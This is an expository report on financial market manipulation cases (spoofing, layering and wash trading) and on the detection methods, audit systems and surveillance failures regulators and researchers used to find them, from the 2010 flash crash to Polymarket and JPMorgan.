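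His emails contradicted him. In June 2009 he had asked a software company for a "cancel if close" function, which would withdraw an order when the market approached it. Records of his trading at his later broker showed that he used one program for more than 99% of the layered orders and nearly always used a different one for his real trades. As in Coscia's case, instructions to a programmer were some of the best evidence of intent. If a program had learned the pattern by trial and error, there would have been no such instructions.

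The authorities found Sarao through an anonymous outsider rather than through their own analysis of the crash. The outsider spent hundreds of hours on the data before taking the evidence to the CFTC, according to their law firm, Hagens Berman. The firm has reason to praise its client, but the long delay fits its account. Prosecutors filed charges in February 2015, almost five years after the crash and nearly six after CME Group first contacted Sarao.

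Themis Trading, a brokerage firm, asked why it had taken so long to act against Sarao when CME Group had known of his behaviour since 2009. Missing data can't have been the main reason. All his E-mini orders went to one exchange and carried a code that identified him. On the day of the crash, he amended orders for more than 20 million contracts, while the rest of the market amended orders for fewer than 19 million. He would have topped a simple table of amendments by trader. But the official account of the crash concentrated on who had sold, and nearly all of his layered orders went unfilled.

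### Did he cause the crash?

Congress passed the spoofing ban two months after the crash, so prosecutors charged Sarao's trading on the day of the crash as fraud and manipulation. They also said he had contributed to the crash. An academic expert had found that the E-mini price typically fell while his layered orders were in the book and rebounded when he withdrew them. In a sample from April and May 2010, sell orders exceeded buy orders by an average of about 3,000 contracts when he was layering orders, compared with about 500 at other times.

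Aldrich and his co-authors tested how much such an imbalance moves the price. Many earlier studies had used only completed trades, but they had the ten best prices on each side of the order book, recorded to the millisecond. For 34 days in 2010 and 2011, they fitted the equation

price change over five seconds = *a* + *b* × (contracts for sale − contracts wanted),

using the order book from the five seconds before. They estimated *b* separately for different distances from the best price. At the levels where Sarao usually operated, an extra 2,400 contracts for sale went with a fall of at most 0.0135 basis points, where a basis point is a hundredth of a percent. In the crash, the E-mini fell by about 500 basis points. When they left out the day of the crash, they could no longer distinguish the effect from zero.

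Sarao kept his orders in place for more than two hours, so comparing a five-second effect with the whole crash is a little unfair to the prosecutors. But adding up the effect over the roughly 1,700 five-second intervals in that period gives only about 23 basis points, or 35 using the 3,600 contracts he displayed at his peak. The price fell 361 basis points over those hours. Sarao also withdrew his layered orders at 2:40 p.m., a minute or two before the steepest part of the crash, though he was still entering other large orders and cancelling most of them.

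The main weakness of this test is that it measures an average, mostly from ordinary days, and the effect could be larger when buyers are already leaving. Aldrich and colleagues acknowledged that some programs might have stopped trading because of orders far from the best price, and that nobody could rule this out afterwards. They still thought the fund's selling, in markets already unsettled that day, was a sufficient explanation.

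Sarao pleaded guilty in November 2016 to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud. The CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016) reports sanctions of more than $38 million and his admission that he had contributed to an extreme imbalance in the order book. This is narrower than admitting that he caused the crash, and the evidence that he caused it is weak. His method was profitable without a crash. On 27 April 2010, for example, he made $821,389 by buying and selling 95,229 contracts, or $8.63 per contract, which is less than the $12.50 value of one tick.

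### Taking a detector apart

Exchanges don't usually publish their detection rules, but the measures in these two cases are enough to build a simple detector. It checks each large order for signs of a spoof:

1. **Size against the book.** The order makes up at least 30% of everything displayed on its side. A percentage adapts to busy and quiet markets better than a fixed number of shares. To catch layering, the detector first has to add up all the orders that one trader has on that side.
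2. **Distance from the best price.** The order is within three ticks of it. Further away, an order has less influence, and many patient investors leave orders there.
3. **Time to cancellation.** The trader cancels within one second, with little or nothing filled.
4. **A fill on the opposite side.** The same trader sells while the large buy order is in the book, or buys while a large sell order is there.

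A practical detector would also count repetitions and raise an alert only after, say, ten matches in a day. The example below leaves out that count and shows how the detector would treat ten large orders, none of which traded, in an invented share with a one-cent tick.

| Time | Share of its side | Ticks from best price | Cancelled after | Opposite fill | What it was |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9:31 | 70% | 1 | 0.4 seconds | Yes | Spoof |
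| 9:42 | 40% | 1 | 0.7 seconds | Yes | Market maker changing its quote |
| 9:50 | 60% | 2 | 0.9 seconds | Yes | Spoof |
| 10:04 | 65% | 1 | 0.5 seconds | No | Fund correcting a mistake |
| 10:15 | 45% | 3 | 4 seconds | Yes | Spoof |
| 10:23 | 50% | 1 | 3 seconds | Yes | Market maker changing its quote |
| 10:40 | 35% | 2 | 45 seconds | Yes | Market maker changing its quote |
| 10:52 | 55% | 3 | 10 minutes | Yes | Spoof |
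| 11:10 | 30% | 2 | 4 minutes | Yes | Market maker reacting to news |
| 11:31 | 40% | 3 | 8 minutes | Yes | Market maker closing for lunch |

With a limit of one second, the detector flags the orders at 9:31, 9:42 and 9:50. Two of these are spoofs and one is honest. It passes over the 10:04 order, despite its size and speed, because the fund sold nothing. It also misses two spoofs that lasted longer. Relaxing the time limit, and nothing else, finds them at a price:

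| Time limit | Spoofs found | Spoofs missed | False alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 seconds | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 minute | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 15 minutes | 4 | 0 | 5 |

Catching the last spoof produces two more false alerts than the one-minute limit did. A real market would produce far more, because honest orders outnumber spoofs by thousands to one.

With the size threshold raised to 45% and a 15-minute limit, the detector would find all four spoofs and raise only one false alert. But a spoofer with slightly smaller orders would escape, and nobody could have known to choose 45% without already knowing which orders were spoofs. Investigators rarely know this when they set thresholds. Later detectors, trained on labelled examples, face the same difficulty.

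### What the rules caught

A one-second limit would have caught Coscia, since more than 99% of his large orders were gone by then. It could also have caught one of Sarao's lesser techniques, briefly displaying an order for 2,000 contracts. In March 2014 he entered a buy order of that size and, within a fifth of a second, an order to sell 169. After 20 of those had sold, he cancelled the big order. The whole sequence took little more than a second, so the exact limit would matter.

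Sarao's main method is harder to detect. On the day of the crash, his layered orders made up at most 29% of the sell side, just under the detector's 30% threshold. They were also in the book for more than two hours, so even the 15-minute limit would miss them. Lowering the size threshold to 20% would fix the size problem but produce more false alerts. Whether the time limit would miss the orders depends on how the software treats amendments. If it counts each price change as a cancellation followed by a new order, Sarao's orders lasted between two and three seconds on average. With a 20% size threshold and a five-second limit, the detector could then have flagged him repeatedly that afternoon.

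Simple rules needed no past examples of spoofing to learn from, took little computing power to run on millions of orders, and let anybody check why they had raised an alert. An exchange official could explain to a jury that Coscia's small orders were a hundred times more likely to trade than his large ones, but a jury would find it much harder to assess a score from a complicated statistical model. The rules also worked well against people who repeated one pattern all day, which traders have to do if they earn a few dollars per contract.

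They could detect only patterns that somebody had already described. A rule written for quick cancellations misses orders that stay open and are moved instead. It also works only if both halves of the scheme appear under one name, and traders could split the halves among many accounts, as the next section describes. But in Sarao's case, CME Group and his broker both saw the signs and asked him about them. If his answers were enough to end the matter, better thresholds would not have helped much.

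### The Consolidated Audit Trail

Sarao's orders were all on one exchange, but investigators studying the flash crash in US shares had to deal with many trading venues, each with its own records. The preliminary study in May 2010 covered 19 billion traded shares and the best bid and offer in more than 7,800 securities for every millisecond of the day, according to Euromoney's *CFTC and SEC review the flash crash* (2010). The study left out orders behind the best price.

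In *A Step in the Right Direction*, Thomases describes how dozens of regulators spent four months reconstructing a few hours of trading. They had to combine separate audit trails from FINRA and the exchanges, and some of the data was inconsistent, wrong, or hard to access. Aldrich and his co-authors later found that public reports of trades in a large fund tracking the S&P 500 were also delayed, and that the delays grew to as much as 90 seconds as the crash developed. They could not tell whether the delays were a symptom of the crash or had helped to cause it.

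The SEC proposed the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) a few weeks after the crash. An SEC official told Markets Media that the agency had largely prepared the proposal beforehand, though the crash greatly strengthened the case for it. The final rule, Rule 613, followed in 2012 and required exchanges and FINRA to build the system for US shares and options. It didn't cover futures, so the CAT would have made the stock-market crash easier to reconstruct but wouldn't have shown what Sarao was doing in the E-mini.

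The SEC also dropped its original plan for real-time reporting. WilmerHale's *SEC Adopts Consolidated Audit Trail Rule* notes that the final version let firms report as late as 8 a.m. on the next trading day. The CAT could therefore help reconstruct events and build cases, but it could not stop a crash that lasted five minutes.

The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) took far longer to build than planned. The SEC approved the exchanges' plan only in 2016. In September 2023, SEC commissioner Lizarraga (2023) said in *Statement on Order Approving CAT Revised Funding Model* that the system was still not fully in place, though the agency was already using its data.

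Much of the dispute was about who should pay. The exchanges and FINRA had paid the whole cost since 2012, and in 2023 the SEC approved a funding arrangement that also charged brokers. Citadel Securities and a trade group sued, and a federal appeals court threw out the arrangement in July 2025. Bloomberg Law's *SEC to Reduce Audit Trail Funding Costs After Citadel Court Win* (2025) reports that the court delayed the effect of its ruling to give the SEC time to do a new economic analysis. The SEC approved a replacement in March 2026.

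In September 2025 the SEC reduced the requirements for the Consolidated Audit Trail. According to InvestmentNews' *SEC moves to cut costs for Consolidated Audit Trail after court setback*, the changes removed some search functions and allowed the deletion of data more than five years old. The SEC said this would not harm the system's main purpose, but it may hurt cases that take years to bring. Prosecutors charged Sarao in February 2015 with a scheme that began in June 2009, so under a five-year limit, data from the first months of his trading could already have been deleted.

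The other long argument was about privacy. The original plan was to collect personal details about investors alongside their trades. Critics objected to a single database that could show the government, or a hacker, what millions of people had bought and sold. Supporters answered that investigators need to know quickly when several accounts belong to one person. The critics mostly won. The SEC began exempting firms from reporting certain personal details in February 2025, and its chairman wrote in August 2026 that such reporting had ended (Atkins, 2026, *SEC Chair Says Fundamental Changes Should be Made to CAT*).

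In November 2026, the SEC proposed to repeal Rule 613 and run the CAT itself. Under the proposal, the 29 exchanges and associations would lose responsibility for the system, and Congress would pay for it out of the federal budget (Legis1, *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data*, 2026). Exchanges and brokers would keep reporting substantially the same data. Traders Magazine's *SIFMA Statement on SEC Proposal to Restructure the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026) records the main brokers' association's support for the plan. The public can comment until 25 January 2027, and Atkins expects the transition will probably not be complete until late 2027, according to FTF News.

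## Layering rings and wash trading across many accounts, 2012–2026

Coscia and Sarao each placed both deceptive and real orders under one name, so an exchange could find most of the evidence in that trader's records. Other manipulators spread their trading over dozens of accounts, several brokers and more than one market. Investigators had to work out which accounts belonged together before they could look for a pattern.

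### Avalon and its broker

Avalon FA was a day-trading firm based in Kyiv. It funded groups of traders, mostly in Eastern Europe and Asia, who used sub-accounts of its master account at Lek Securities, a New York broker. The SEC's *Complaint* (2017) alleged that these traders layered US stocks hundreds of thousands of times between December 2010 and September 2016, making more than $21 million.

On 20 July 2015, for example, one of them targeted the retailer Cabela's when the best bid was $51.09. In 21 seconds, the trader entered 16 buy orders for a total of 3,500 shares, at generally rising prices. Other buyers followed, and the trader sold them 1,400 shares at $51.23 and cancelled the remaining buy orders. Then 13 sell orders pushed the price back down, and the trader bought 1,400 shares at an average of $51.05. The trader made roughly $230 in about a minute.

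Sub-accounts have ordinary uses, but they can let several people trade under one customer's name. Nasdaq (2019) warned in a disciplinary action that traders could use them to place both buy and sell orders in the same stock.

Nathan Fayyer, one of Avalon's principals, advertised the firm to recruits as one of the few that still allowed layering, and charged higher fees for it. He told one group leader that "we will see right away if you are layering", so Avalon apparently had its own way of detecting layering, which it used for billing.

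Lek received its first warnings in 2012. In July 2013 Bats, a stock exchange, told the broker that it had counted 1,700 instances of layering in two days. Bats had checked who was trading on the other side while the suspicious orders were in the book, and kept finding Lek's identification number. This check worked because both halves of the scheme came through the same broker. Lek then sent Avalon's orders to other exchanges instead of Bats. That November another exchange, Direct Edge, warned Lek that Avalon seemed to be splitting related trades between Lek and other brokers.

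Lek had introduced a control in February 2013 that blocked further orders when the numbers of a trader's buy and sell orders differed by more than ten. After Avalon complained, Lek raised the limit for Avalon's master account to 100. The control also did nothing if the false orders came before the real one, the sequence a trader had described to Lek's chief executive, Sam Lek, the year before.

Avalon was Lek's most lucrative customer. Sergey Pustelnik, one of the Lek employees responsible for its account, secretly controlled part of Avalon and took a share of its profits. Even a better alert would therefore have gone to people who had a financial reason to ignore it.

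A judge entered final judgments against Lek Securities and its chief executive in October 2019, according to the SEC (2019). The next month, a jury found Avalon, Fayyer and Pustelnik liable after a three-week trial. The SEC put the proceeds from layering and a second scheme at more than $25 million.

### Losing money in one market to make it in another

Avalon's second scheme used stock trades to move the price of options. On 3 October 2014, it bought 32,549 shares in the footwear company Deckers in less than nine minutes. That was about 70% of all trading in the stock, and the price rose by 0.8%. The rise made put options on Deckers cheaper, because a put option is the right to sell shares at a set price and loses value when the share price goes up. Avalon bought puts covering 95,100 shares, then sold its Deckers stock, which helped push the price down again. It lost $29,707 on the shares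 and made $54,640 on the options.

The detectors described in the last section would have found little here, because the stock orders that moved the price were actually executed. Anyone who monitored only the stock market would have seen a buyer who paid too much and sold at a loss. According to the SEC, Avalon did this more than 600 times and made over $7 million. It moved the scheme to another broker for a while, then returned to Lek when the new broker objected.

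### Counting layering without labels

No record said which of Avalon's orders were false. The SEC's expert, the finance professor Terrence Hendershott, therefore had to choose a definition and then argue that it fitted. A 2019 ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York sets out his five criteria:

1. One trader had both buy and sell orders in the same stock.
2. All the orders ended within 60 seconds, by trading or cancellation.
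3. One side, the "loud" side, had at least twice as many visible orders and shares as the other, "quiet" side.
4. At least three times as many shares traded on the quiet side as on the loud side.
5. No loud order arrived more than a second after the quiet side had finished.

About 2 million episodes met the first three criteria, and 675,504 met all five. They made up less than 5% of Avalon's trading volume but more than 45% of its trading revenue.

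Hendershott then checked these episodes against facts that he had not used to select them. A market maker that already holds too many shares tries to sell some, so it should have more orders on the sell side. But when Avalon held shares at the start of an episode, it had more orders on the buy side 88% of the time. This is good evidence against the most obvious innocent explanation, that Avalon was making markets.

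He also looked at prices in 87,000 of the episodes. In 62% of the cases where the loud orders were to buy, the price was higher by the time Avalon sold, compared with the 50% he expected by chance. This check is less convincing because a sell order placed above the market usually trades only after the price has risen, whether or not the seller caused the rise.

A defence expert objected that the two-to-one and three-to-one ratios were not based on any law or published study, and that ten-to-one ratios would leave far fewer episodes. He added that FINRA's reports to Lek for seven months of 2016 had flagged only a fifth of the episodes Hendershott found. Loud orders also stayed in the book for ten seconds on average, and more than half were at the best price or better, so other traders could have accepted them.

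The judge let Hendershott testify, but found the defence expert unqualified to give most of his opinions and excluded them. Hendershott did not have to match FINRA's count, because a regulator's screen and a trial analysis serve different purposes. He also did not have to prove intent, which was for the jury to decide. The ruling did not settle how many layering episodes there were. FINRA may have missed four-fifths of them, or Hendershott's criteria may have included some honest trading.

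His first criterion also requires the same trader to be on both sides. If Avalon's traders had placed the loud orders in one account and the quiet ones in another, he would have had to link the accounts before counting anything.

### Helper and winner accounts

A group of traders based mainly in China divided its orders between two sets of accounts, according to the SEC's *Complaint* (2019). The group used "helper" accounts to place several small orders that moved the price of a thinly traded stock. It then used "winner" accounts, often at a different broker, to trade a larger amount at the new price. Afterward, the group cancelled the remaining helper orders and often repeated the process in the opposite direction.

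The helpers' orders went to public exchanges and the winners' orders to private trading venues, so the two rarely traded with each other. A helper's broker saw small orders and cancellations with little apparent profit, while a winner's broker saw good trades and no false orders.

The SEC (2019) charged 18 defendants and said they had used over a hundred accounts at several brokers to manipulate more than 3,000 securities, making over $31 million. The SEC reported that final judgments in 2022 put the profit above $35 million and ordered 16 defendants to pay more than $73.5 million. A 2025 settlement with one of the two central figures refers to more than 3,900 securities (SEC, *Xiaosong Wang*).

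Brokers had detected some of this manipulative trading years earlier, and by early 2013 they had closed at least four accounts belonging to Jiali Wang, the other central figure. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Criminal Complaint* (2019), he then began trading through accounts in other people's names. In December 2014, one broker closed accounts belonging to both men, which they had accessed hundreds of times from the same computer. Each closure left the group's other accounts open.

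The SEC said that its staff had uncovered the connections between "seemingly unrelated accounts". SEC Actions' *The SEC and Data Analytics*, a commentary on the case, presents it as a product of the agency's data analysis. The links themselves were mundane. The SEC listed 15 other defendants and what connected their accounts with the two men:

- All 15 had accounts that someone had accessed from the same internet address as one of the two men's accounts.
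- Nine had accounts that someone had accessed from the same device.
- Six had sent money to one of the two men's accounts or received money from one.

Only four of the 15 shared nothing but an internet address with them. A shared address is weak evidence by itself, since families, offices and hotel guests often share one. The evidence was much stronger when the address belonged to Xiaosong Wang's condominium in Massachusetts and the account's owner was not in the United States. Investigators also found that several accounts had been opened with the same email addresses, and that one application included a copy of Xiaosong Wang's bank statement with the name changed.

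### How investigators join accounts

Ownership records don't show who controls an account when the named owner is not the person trading. Even the Consolidated Audit Trail records two people who lend their names to the same trader as separate customers. Investigators therefore also examine the devices used, the flow of money and the trading itself.

Suppose two accounts each trade 50 different stocks in a week, out of 4,000 thinly traded ones. If they chose at random, they would have about 0.6 stocks in common on average (50 × 50 / 4,000). If they have 30 in common, something connects them, though their owners might only read the same newsletter.

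Timing helps to separate these possibilities. A newsletter could lead both accounts to buy at once, but it would not lead one account, hundreds of times, to enter small sell orders just before the other buys and cancel them just after. The Justice Department also pointed out that trading in the borrowed accounts often made no economic sense except as a way to benefit another account.

Searching a whole market for coordinated accounts will also find some that match by coincidence. 10,000 accounts form nearly 50 million pairs, so a match with a one-in-a-million chance of occurring innocently will turn up about 50 times. An investigator who starts with one suspicious account and looks for its partners has only 9,999 pairs to check.

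Joining pairs into groups can also link unrelated accounts. If account A shares an internet address with B, and B once sent money to C, software may put all three in one cluster even though A and C have no connection. One widely shared address could add hundreds of unrelated accounts. Requiring two independent kinds of link reduces this problem but misses people like the four defendants connected only by an address.

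Some links disappear when each account runs its own trading program:

| Link | Innocent explanation | If each account runs its own program |
|---|---|---|
| Same owner or controller | A firm may run several separate strategies | Survives if one person or firm controls the programs |
| Same device or internet address | Family, office or shared network | Disappears if the programs run on separate servers |
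| Money moving between accounts | Relatives and business partners | Survives if profits end up in one place |
| Synchronised orders | Same news, data or model | Survives, but copies of one program may produce them without coordinating |
| Repeated trades with each other | Few other traders in a small market | Survives if the accounts trade with each other |

Unrelated traders who rent servers from the same cloud company could falsely appear linked. If learning agents with different owners came to coordinate by trial and error, investigators might find no common owner, device or money. They would then have only the trading patterns, which have more innocent explanations than the other kinds of evidence.

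### Fake volume on crypto exchanges

Many cryptocurrency exchanges publish their trades but not who made them. Researchers can't link accounts to one another, so they must judge whether the trades as a whole look real. An exchange also has a reason to fake trades, because websites rank exchanges by volume and a high rank attracts customers.

Lin William Cong and three co-authors compared regulated exchanges with unregulated ones in *Crypto Wash Trading* (2021), using three tests.

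The first uses Benford's law. In many sets of numbers that range from very small to very large, the first digit is *d* with probability

log₁₀(1 + 1/*d*).

About 30% of the numbers start with 1, and fewer than 5% with 9. If a program picked trade sizes evenly between 1 and 10 coins, each first digit would appear about 11% of the time.

The second test checks for round trade sizes. People like to buy amounts such as 1 coin or 500, so honest trades cluster at round sizes, while a program that generates sizes at random produces few round ones.

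The third concerns the largest trades. In ordinary markets, the share of trades bigger than *x* falls roughly in proportion to *x*^(−α), with α usually between 1 and 2. If α is 1.5, trades above 100 coins should be about 32 times rarer than trades above 10. Fake trades that a program generates within a narrow range of sizes would not follow this curve.

Failing a test suggests that something is wrong but doesn't show how much volume is fake. To estimate that amount, Cong and his co-authors used the ratio of unrounded to rounded trading on regulated exchanges as a benchmark. Suppose the benchmark ratio is three to one, and an unregulated exchange reports $10 million of rounded trades and $90 million of unrounded ones. Only $30 million of unrounded trades would be expected, so the other $60 million, or 60% of the total, would count as fake. With this approach, they estimated that wash trading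 averaged more than 70% of reported volume on unregulated exchanges.

The estimate depends heavily on the benchmark. Legitimate trading programs also trade in unrounded amounts, so if they are more common on unregulated exchanges, the method counts some of their trades as fake. Using Benford's law instead, Cong and colleagues estimated only 16.3%, which they regarded as a lower bound because fake trades can fit the law too. Wash trading appears to be a serious problem by either estimate, but the gap between them leaves its extent uncertain.

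Real labels are rare. Sirolly, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading*, describe one exception, a study by Aloosh and Li of leaked records from Mt. Gox, a bitcoin exchange that collapsed. The records identified accounts, which showed that 1.4% of volume from 2011 to 2013 came from trades with the same buyer and seller. Aloosh and Li used these trades to check statistical tests like Cong's. The labels are certain, but they cover only the crudest kind of wash trading on one exchange.

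Motives also provide indirect support. Amiram, Lyandres and Rabetti estimated more wash trading where exchanges faced more competition, as one would expect if the exchanges were faking volume to climb the rankings.

*Detecting unusual trading patterns on cryptocurrency exchanges by means of complexity measures* (2026) still looks for signs that a market as a whole behaves abnormally, not for individual wash trades, which would take account or order-book data to identify. A program that copied the sizes and timing of real trades might pass every test of this kind.

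### NexFundAI

US investigators found a way to get reliable labels in 2024. The FBI set up a cryptocurrency token called NexFundAI and a company supposedly behind it. Undercover staff then talked to firms that offered "market making" for new tokens. In October 2024, federal prosecutors in Massachusetts charged 18 people and companies in a wider crypto investigation and alleged that three of the firms, ZM Quant, CLS Global and MyTrade, had wash traded NexFundAI or agreed to do so.

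Like the lawyers who arranged odd-eighth quotes on Nasdaq in the 1990s, the investigators actively sought out evidence. They knew the token had no real business behind it, and they had heard the firms explain what they were selling. CLS Global pleaded guilty in 2025 and agreed to pay about $428,000.

The operation proved that fake volume was for sale, but we can't use it to estimate how much of the market was fake. The investigators chose whom to approach, and an exchange that invented its own trades would have had no reason to respond to them. For studying learning agents, the closest equivalent would be a market that investigators build themselves, where they know every participant and can see every order.

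### Scoring every wallet on Polymarket

Polymarket is a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Trades settle on a public blockchain, so anyone can see which wallets (the equivalent of accounts) traded with each other, but not who owns them. During the period Sirolly and colleagues studied, users did not have to prove their identity and paid no trading fees. Many hoped Polymarket would give tokens to its most active users, which gave them a reason to fake trading volume.

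In November 2024, the wallets MAY175 and MAY176 passed the same 7,291 contracts back and forth about 90 times in half an hour. At roughly 98 cents per contract, this created about $645,000 of volume with less than $15,000 of capital. Then an outsider happened to take one side of a trade, and the wallets had to clear the leftover positions. They belonged to a set of 200 wallets with similar names that traded more than 116 million contracts and lost a combined $57.86.

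Older detectors looked for closed loops, in which a group of wallets trade among themselves and each ends up with what it started with. An outsider's trade would break such a loop. Other groups avoided simple loops. In one market, 16 wallets passed 95 contracts along a chain of 985 trades before selling them to outsiders.

Sirolly and his co-authors, most of them at Columbia University, instead gave every wallet a score between 0 and 1. The starting score is the share of a wallet's volume in markets where it closed a position, meaning that it bought and later sold nearly everything, or the reverse. Wash traders do this constantly to reuse their money, but so do many honest traders. The method therefore updates each score repeatedly:

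new score = ½ × starting score + ½ × average score of the wallet's trading partners,

with each partner weighted by volume. On Polymarket, the scores settled after 12 rounds.

An honest day trader starts with a score of 1 because they always close their positions. If their trading partners average 0.2, the score settles at ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.2 = 0.6. A wash-trading wallet that does 98% of its trading with partners scoring 1, and the rest with outsiders scoring 0.2, ends up at 0.992.

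The last step is to choose, for each market, the threshold between 0.8 and 0.99 at which the flagged wallets trade least with everyone else. If more than 10% of their volume involves outsiders at every threshold, the method flags nothing in that market. Otherwise, it counts a trade as a likely wash trade when both wallets score at or above the chosen threshold.

Applied to 29 billion contracts traded between November 2022 and October 2025, the method flagged 24% of all volume and 14% of wallets. The share changed a great deal over time:

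| Period | Share of weekly volume flagged |
|---|---|
| Before July 2024 | Very little |
| December 2024 | Nearly 60% |
| June to late September 2025 | Less than 5% |
| Early October 2025 | About 20% |

It also varied by subject, from 3% in markets about cryptocurrencies to 45% in sports.

These shares, including the headline figure of 24%, count contracts, so they are a poor guide to how much money changed hands. Wash traders often chose contracts that cost a fraction of a cent, because these produce the most volume for the least capital. In a market on whether Nicolae Ciucă would win Romania's 2024 presidential election, people traded 326.5 million contracts for only $2.6 million, and the method flagged 98.5% of those contracts.

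### Checking the scores

The researchers called their figures estimates, according to Fortune's (2025) report on the first version of the study. They had no labels, so they compared the results with several kinds of evidence that the scores do not use.

The best evidence was direct transfers of funds between wallets, outside any trade, which suggest a common owner. Such transfers connected one network of 1,028 wallets, which traced back to a single wallet that had sent about $5,000 to each of six others. The method flagged 99.9% of the trading within this network.

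TheSpeed and prices of the trades were also consistent with wash trading. Among wallets that closed positions, 44% of high-scoring ones typically did so in less than a minute, compared with 6% of low-scoring ones. More than 96% of the high-scoring group usually closed within a cent of their opening price, compared with 35% of the low-scoring group. However, fast market makers also have good reason to trade this way.

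The paper also tests an older method that looks for closed loops. The new method flagged about 80% of the volume that the older one flagged, while the older one flagged only 27% of the volume that the new one did. The new method may catch more wash trading or raise more false alerts, but the comparison doesn't show which.

In some cases the new method clearly did worse than the older one. One group of 890 wallets traded in triangles, and some of its members were left holding contracts when a triangle failed to close. This lowered their scores, and the new method caught 9% of the group's internal trading, while the older one caught 72%. The new method missed another group, of 1,816 wallets, entirely. That group's central wallet always kept at least 3,000 contracts, so it rarely counted as having closed a position.

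Some of the checks are partly circular. The paper found several of its example groups by starting with suspicious wallets and adding others that often traded with them, so it is no surprise that these groups trade mainly among themselves. It also set two of the method's limits by choosing values that worked well on markets where the trading pattern looked obviously strange. Both steps are reasonable without labels, but they make the method look more accurate than an independent test might.

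The method also worked less well in the biggest markets. It flagged nothing in the contracts on whether Donald Trump or Kamala Harris would win the 2024 election, because no threshold separated the suspicious wallets from the rest well enough. Chaos Labs, a crypto research firm, had estimated that about a third of trading on the presidential race was fake. A ring is harder to isolate among so many honest traders, so a result of zero doesn't mean there was no fake trading.

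On Polymarket, 200 similarly named wallets traded 116 million contracts, almost entirely with each other, for no profit. According to TokenPost, the statistician Harry Crane regards claims of manipulation on Polymarket in general as exaggerated or politically driven. That may be true of some claims about its election odds, but it doesn't explain this trading pattern.

The fall in 2025 is also hard to interpret. Polymarket may have acted against wash traders, or the traders may have learned to keep some contracts and trade with more outsiders. Sirolly and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities and note that people would have a reason to evade their method if an exchange adopted it.

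### New estimates in 2026

Later studies of Polymarket show that results depend heavily on how wash trading is defined. *Whether Is Not When* (2026) used the same scoring method to clean its data before studying how well prices predict the timing of events. It calculated scores only from the markets it examined and flagged 13.8% of the contracts traded there.

*The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (2026) used a simpler rule, which measures how concentrated a wallet's trading is by squaring the share of its volume done with each partner and adding up the results. A wallet that does 70% of its trading with one partner and 30% with another scores 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58, and the study excluded purchases by any wallet that scored 0.5 or above. These wallets accounted for 17.7% of all wallets but only 3.9% of the money spent. The rule probably flagged many harmless newcomers, since anyone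 who has traded just once scores 1.

In *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market*, Dubach (2026) looked directly for wallets trading with themselves or reversing trades with the same partner. Across 600 markets in early 2026, the typical share of such trading was 1%, and the highest was 22%. Dubach calls this a lower bound because the rule misses rings that use many wallets.

These numbers can't show whether wash trading fell after 2025, because the studies used different markets and counted different things. To measure a trend, researchers would have to apply one rule to the same kinds of market throughout and check that traders had not adapted to it.

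The network method could also wrongly flag unrelated trading programs, an error that matters more as programs do more of the trading. Two unrelated market-making programs in a quiet market might both close their positions quickly and trade mainly with each other. Sirolly and colleagues argue that this could happen by accident in one market but is unlikely in every market a wallet uses, so they combine a wallet's trades across all of them. The argument is sound for people who choose their markets independently. It would be weaker if a few popular programs traded in the same hundreds of markets around the clock, because they would repeatedly trade with each other even if nobody had planned it.

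## Why installed surveillance missed billions of orders, 2014–2024

Every detector described so far can only analyze the orders it receives. JPMorgan, the biggest US bank, took about seven years to notice that its surveillance software was receiving almost none of the orders the bank was responsible for on one US exchange. During that time, it paid $920 million over spoofing by its own traders and told regulators how much its surveillance had improved.

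### The 2020 settlement

Between 2008 and 2016, traders on JPMorgan's precious metals and Treasury desks placed hundreds of thousands of spoof orders in futures. The CFTC's *In the Matter of JPMorgan Chase & Co* (2020) describes several of them to the millisecond. In one from 2011, a trader bought 50 Treasury note futures with the help of an offer to sell 3,000 that stayed open for less than a third of a second.

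The CFTC found that JPMorgan gained $172 million from the scheme and that the market lost $312 million. In September 2020, the bank agreed to pay both amounts plus a penalty of $436 million. The total of $920.2 million was the largest amount the CFTC had ever imposed (CFTC, 2020). The Justice Department announced a settlement of about the same size that day, but it was mostly the same money because each agency credited what JPMorgan paid to the other.

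Before 2014, JPMorgan's surveillance system could not effectively identify spoofing. The bank had a newer tool from 2014 but failed to act on a series of warnings, including its own surveillance alerts, inquiries from CME Group and the CFTC, and allegations from one of its traders. The spoofing continued until 2016.

The improvements that JPMorgan described to the CFTC in 2020 mainly addressed the second failure. The bank had hired hundreds of compliance officers. It said it monitored more than 40 futures and options exchanges and used three main types of spoofing and layering alerts in SMARTS, an outside supplier's surveillance system. Independent testers checked how staff had handled alerts, including alerts nobody had escalated, and monthly reports broke down spoofing alerts by trader and desk. A separate system scanned about 100 million electronic messages a month, and analysts reviewed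 every alert it raised.

The Department of Justice's *JPMorgan Chase & Co. Agrees To Pay $920 Million* cites these changes among its reasons for not requiring an independent monitor. The changes made it harder for staff to ignore an alert. But neither checking alerts nor counting monitored exchanges can reveal orders that the software never received. A bank could list an exchange as monitored even if its software received only 1% of the orders from that exchange.

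### Orders that never reached the software

While connecting a new exchange in June 2021, JPMorgan discovered that its surveillance of several others was incomplete. A worldwide review found gaps on at least 30 trading venues. The worst was on a US futures exchange that the CFTC's *In the Matter of J.P. Morgan Securities LLC* (2024) does not name. The bank had failed to monitor billions of order messages there between 2014 and 2021, more than 99% of the total.

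According to JPMorgan, these messages came largely from three big algorithmic trading firms with sponsored access, which lets a client send orders directly to the exchange under the broker's name. Because these orders bypass the broker's own systems, the broker needs a record of them from the exchange to monitor them.

JPMorgan had not set up some of the data feeds correctly. Every quarter it checked whether certain surveillance systems were receiving complete data. It skipped feeds that came directly from exchanges because it assumed that an exchange was a "golden source" whose data needed no testing. But even if an exchange records every order perfectly, a broker may load only a hundredth of those records into its surveillance system.

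The gap may have done less harm than its size suggests. The exchange still had its own record of the orders and could check it for spoofing. InvestmentNews' *JPMorgan fined $348M for falling short on trading surveillance* (2024) quotes a bank spokesperson, who said that the bank had found the problem itself and that its review of the missed data had found no employee misconduct or harm to clients or the market. But the bank did that review itself, and the review was still unfinished a month earlier. The CFTC ordered the bank to complete it and report any misconduct.

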